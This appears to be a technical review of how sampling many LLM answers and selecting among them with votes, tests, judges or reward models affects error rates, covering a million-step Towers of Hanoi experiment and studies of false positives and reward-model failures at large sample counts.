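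The saving can be very large when difficulty varies. With α = β = 1 and a limit of 1,000 candidates per question, a system that stops at the first acceptable answer draws 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 candidates on average, or about 7.5. Its failure rate is the same as if it had drawn all 1,000 every time. But it has to recognise an acceptable answer, which takes more than ranking candidates correctly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies a scheme of this type, which drops each question once it has a correct answer and uses the remaining budget on the others, so the remaining questions are harder on average after each round.

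The other suggestion is to borrow from more powerful codes. Farinhas and colleagues mention translation systems that recombine parts of several candidates. Suppose a leaflet has ten lines and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, independently. A complete translation is right only 2.8% of the time. Given ten translations, a perfect reranker that picks one complete translation fails about 75% of the time, while one that picks the best version of each line separately fails about 0.006% of the time.

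### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combine small pieces with feedback in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and they allowed no mistakes. A model that errs on one move in a thousand would make about a thousand errors.

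They gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

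1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Feedback accounts for much of this reliability. A fixed majority of three votes would be wrong on about three moves in a million and solve the puzzle only 4% of the time. Requiring a lead of three takes an average of 3.006 votes per move and is wrong about once in a billion moves.

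Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without an error. They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because the error rate rose to about 10% in responses much longer than 700 tokens. Discarding these responses helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

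The task suited voting unusually well. Each move has one short right answer, so the system can count exact matches, and the prompt already contained the strategy. The moves were also about equally easy. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. The hidden error rate τ was small for nearly every move. Voting fails on any move where one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and one such move is enough to make a million-move chain fail.

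Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make such repeated errors less likely. They also report early experiments in which the model divided multiplication problems into parts, with votes on each division and each result. The system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

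*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the coding analogy to networks of agents, using density evolution, a method from coding theory that tracks how errors shrink from one decoding round to the next. It finds that the million-step system matches the paper's theory in structure but not in mechanism. The paper's model covers only missing information and would need an extension to handle agents that are confidently wrong.

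*LEAD* (2026) tests voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few moves are much harder than the rest. On those moves the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so more votes did not help. Looking several moves ahead and combining predictions made at different steps worked better, because a prediction from an easier position could correct the error at a hard one.

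## Measurements: the paper's curve fits and later tests of imperfect selection

Farinhas and colleagues tested their laws by fitting the curves to failure rates from real models. They started with a perfect reranker, which fails only when no candidate is acceptable, and chose the Beta parameters α and β that best matched its failure rate across values of N. These parameters describe the generator and its questions. They then kept α and β fixed and chose the Zipf-Mandelbrot parameters γ and q, which describe the reranker, to best match the real reranker's failure rate. They fitted all four parameters on development data and then plotted the curves against unseen test data.

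The code experiment used 400 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, with half kept for testing. DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote 200 programs for each problem. The reranker ran every program on one test and took a majority vote on the outputs. The fit gave α = 0.1, β = 0.309, γ = 0.001 and q = 0.003.

For translation, Farinhas and his coauthors used TICO-19, a set of texts about COVID-19, and had TowerInstruct 13B translate each sentence 50 times into each of three languages. α was 0.1 and β was 0.46. The two rerankers were minimum Bayes risk decoding, with γ = 0.182 and q = 0.001, and quality estimation, with γ = 0.001 and q = 0.005. The curves matched the test data less closely for English to Spanish. They also fitted curves to SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

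These 2024 results come from small models, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems, and the shapes of the curves are more interesting.

### What the fitted values imply

The failure rates below are averages over questions, calculated from the fitted values. They do not appear in the paper, and because they describe the fitted curves, they can differ from the raw measurements.

| Reranker | N | Failure rate at N = 1 | Failure rate at full N | Perfect reranker at full N |
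|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, code | 200 | 24% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Minimum Bayes risk, translation | 50 | 18% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Quality estimation, translation | 50 | 18% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Even the perfect reranker improves slowly on code. With β = 0.309, doubling the number of programs removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures, and reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 25,000 programs per problem, compared with about 450 candidates for translation. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reasons to expect a power law here, but the 25,000 figure extrapolates to 125 times the largest N in the experiment. If the model could never solve four problems out of 200, the failure rate could not fall below 2%, yet the curve up to N = 200 could look much the same.

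The vote does far worse. Its fitted failure rate is about 16% with ten programs and 13% with 200, and it barely falls after that because γ = 0.001 is almost 0, the value at which the failure rate stops falling. For a question with ε = 0.3, the code fit gives a failure rate of 30% with one program, 6.7% with ten, 6.1% with 200 and 6.0% with a million. Proposition 2 still applies, so the rate eventually goes to zero, but it falls as N^−0.001, so halving it takes roughly 10³⁰⁰ times as many programs.

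The fit for quality estimation has the same problem: the failure rate for a question with ε = 0.3 levels off at just under 7%. Only the fit for minimum Bayes risk decoding has a γ that allows noticeable progress. Its exponent, γ/(1 − γ), is about 0.22, so the failure rate eventually falls as N^−0.22, and halving it takes about 23 times as many candidates. Taken at face value, two of these three fits are better evidence for a plateau than for an error-free limit.

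γ is exactly 0.001 in two fits and α is exactly 0.1 for both tasks, which is also a little suspicious. This would happen if the fitting procedure had lower limits at those values, in which case the best fit might be lower still. For γ, that would mean an even flatter curve.

### Why a vote levels off

The Zipf-Mandelbrot model gives the reranker the same distribution of true ranks on every question, but a majority vote behaves differently from problem to problem. Sampling more programs makes the vote more likely to pick the most common output for a problem, whether that output is right or wrong. As the number of programs grows, the chance that a wrong output wins goes to 0 or 1 on each problem (ties aside), and the average across problems levels off at the share whose most common output is wrong.

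A second reason applies to code, where the vote uses only one test. Suppose 70 of 100 programs are right, and another ten are wrong but give the right output on that test. The winning group then has 80 members. If the system returns one of them at random, it fails one time in eight, and drawing more programs in the same proportions does not change that rate.

When γ is close to zero, the fitted curve can reproduce this plateau, so it can match the average quite well while being wrong about individual problems. Fitting a smooth average curve with four parameters, two for the generator and two for the reranker, is a fairly weak check.

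The test set is also small, with only 200 problems. A failure rate of 4.4% is about nine problems, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the vote is much worse than a perfect reranker, but not to distinguish a slow power law from a plateau a point or two above zero.

### One metric in three roles

The translation experiment has a different weakness, in that it uses the same metric to select translations and to evaluate them. A translation counts as acceptable if it scores at least 0.85 on COMET-22, a version of the learned metric from Farinhas's earlier work. COMET-22 also serves as the perfect reranker and as the similarity function in minimum Bayes risk decoding. That method therefore favors translations that score highly on COMET-22 when compared with the other candidates, and the result is then scored with COMET-22 against a human reference.

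This favours minimum Bayes risk decoding over quality estimation, which selects with a different model. If COMET-22 overrates some kind of bad translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding will tend to pick it and the grading will tend to pass it. Some of the gap between 4.8% and 8.5% may be real, but this experiment can't show how much.

Errors in the metric also affect the perfect reranker, and their effect grows with N. Suppose COMET-22 wrongly scores one bad translation in a hundred above 0.85, independently each time. If the model always mistranslates a sentence, at least one of 50 candidates still has about a 40% chance of passing, and the experiment would then count the sentence as a success. The "perfect" curve therefore falls partly because larger sets contain more good translations and partly because they contain more bad ones that the metric scores too high.

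This matters more because rare, dangerous mistakes motivate the paper. A sentence with a wrong dose can be otherwise fluent and accurate, so it may still pass a threshold on a general quality score. Testing the claim about dangerous mistakes directly would require labeling those mistakes.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

The same difficulty arises with code because tests are incomplete. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which first appeared in November 2024 as "Inference Scaling fLaws", measures how much this matters. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted or rejected programs using the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They then used much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to find out which accepted programs were really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

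One false positive came from a task that asks for only the positive numbers in a list. The program converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the ordinary tests. For several of them, the share was so large that even unlimited sampling, filtered by those tests, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Iyengar's formula describes this limit on what sampling can achieve.

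Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program a negative value, and no program a value of 0. When a wrong program was valued at −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in that comparison, even if computation was free. With these values, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the programs it adds are correct. Early attempts meet this threshold because they solve the easy tasks, but later attempts are mostly spent on hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to have passed by luck.

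When a false positive is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The result varies between models. False positives increased much more gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, and the researchers could not identify why.

The downturn doesn't contradict the reranking laws, since it comes from penalizing wrong answers and allowing the system to return nothing. In the paper's framework, the system always answers and every failure counts the same. Those assumptions suit a medicine leaflet poorly, because a missing translation is usually better than one with the wrong dose. The experiment is limited to coding benchmarks with human-written tests, and the right penalty for an error will depend on the use.

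### Better generators, worse verifiers

The paper fits γ and q with one generator. Iyengar has evidence that these values may change with a better generator, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Among 17 models on HumanEval, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two percentages have different denominators. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, then at these acceptance rates about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's errors are harder to detect, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

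With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold separately for each generator. A reranker that only compares one model's candidates with each other is therefore less prone to this problem than a pass-or-fail test, which has no threshold to adjust.

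### Votes and judges that share mistakes

Some of Iyengar's data support the paper's treatment of dependence. On a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, a single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The Beta distribution represents this kind of variation, which the independent formula ε^N does not account for.

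The Beta distribution does less well on software agents. Iyengar treated 175 systems as repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Twenty-six of the issues were not resolved by any system. A Beta distribution fitted to a small sample of systems missed the later coverage by 3.8 percentage points on average, against 1.9 for a simple power law, because it put too little probability on issues that no system could solve. The test is indirect because it used different systems rather than repeated runs of one generator, but it concerns the part of the distribution that determines the failure rate at large N.

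The evidence on selecting an answer is worse for the paper. With thousands of samples per problem, coverage on the MATH problems reaches 98%, while majority voting stays near 43%. So on more than half of the problems, the samples include a right answer but the vote returns a wrong one. Extrapolating from coverage would greatly overestimate how often the system returns a right answer.

When other models judge the answers, they often accept the same wrong ones. On MATH-500, a related set of 500 problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The final success rate hardly changed.

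On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra judgments raised the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 points. A forecast that applied the judges' average accuracy to every question predicted a gain of 10 points. When Iyengar let the judges' accuracy vary by question, the forecast was 4.6 points.

That comparison is relevant to equation 4, which leaves out any link between the reranker's skill and the question's difficulty. On GPQA, the judges' accuracy was linked to difficulty, and ignoring the link doubled the predicted benefit. An error of that size matters to someone deciding how much computation to buy. The error comes from differences between questions, so a curve fitted only to the average can hide it.

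No reranker was best on every benchmark. Returning the answer with the highest combined score from a set of weak verifiers gave 86% to 93% success on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method succeeded only about 43% of the time, less than a single call to a judge.

### When the highest score is wrong

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on much larger pools, with 10,000 existing answers for each pairing of a problem and a generator. The 2,878 pairs came from sets of mathematics and programming problems. Their theory predicts trouble when right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, a pattern they found in about 71% of cases. In the averages for three combinations of dataset and generator, wrong answers' scores had the larger variance in 16 of 18 comparisons.

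Overall accuracy kept rising with more candidates, although the above suggests that most systems should get worse. With one small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192. This is partly because the decline can begin far beyond any practical N, and probably also because variance is a crude measure of the danger. On grade-school mathematics, most of the score distributions had longer tails on the low side. Very low scores increase the variance, but an answer with a very low score is never selected.

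Where accuracy does decline, the drop is severe. On the problems that the researchers classed as showing reward hacking, where a high score no longer goes with a right answer, the same reward model's accuracy rose slightly from 15.8% at 32 candidates to 16.3% at 256, then fell to 3.7% at 8,192. Some fall is expected, since these problems were selected for showing one. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the result for each problem also depends on a handful of top-scoring answers.

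The paper's ranking models can't represent this decline. Yano and colleagues tried to limit it by stopping early when the spread of scores suggested a risk, without using labels. At the full budget, this raised accuracy on the affected problems from 3.7% to 7.9%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged and cut computation by about 28%. But 7.9% is only about half the accuracy the system would have had on those problems with 256 candidates.
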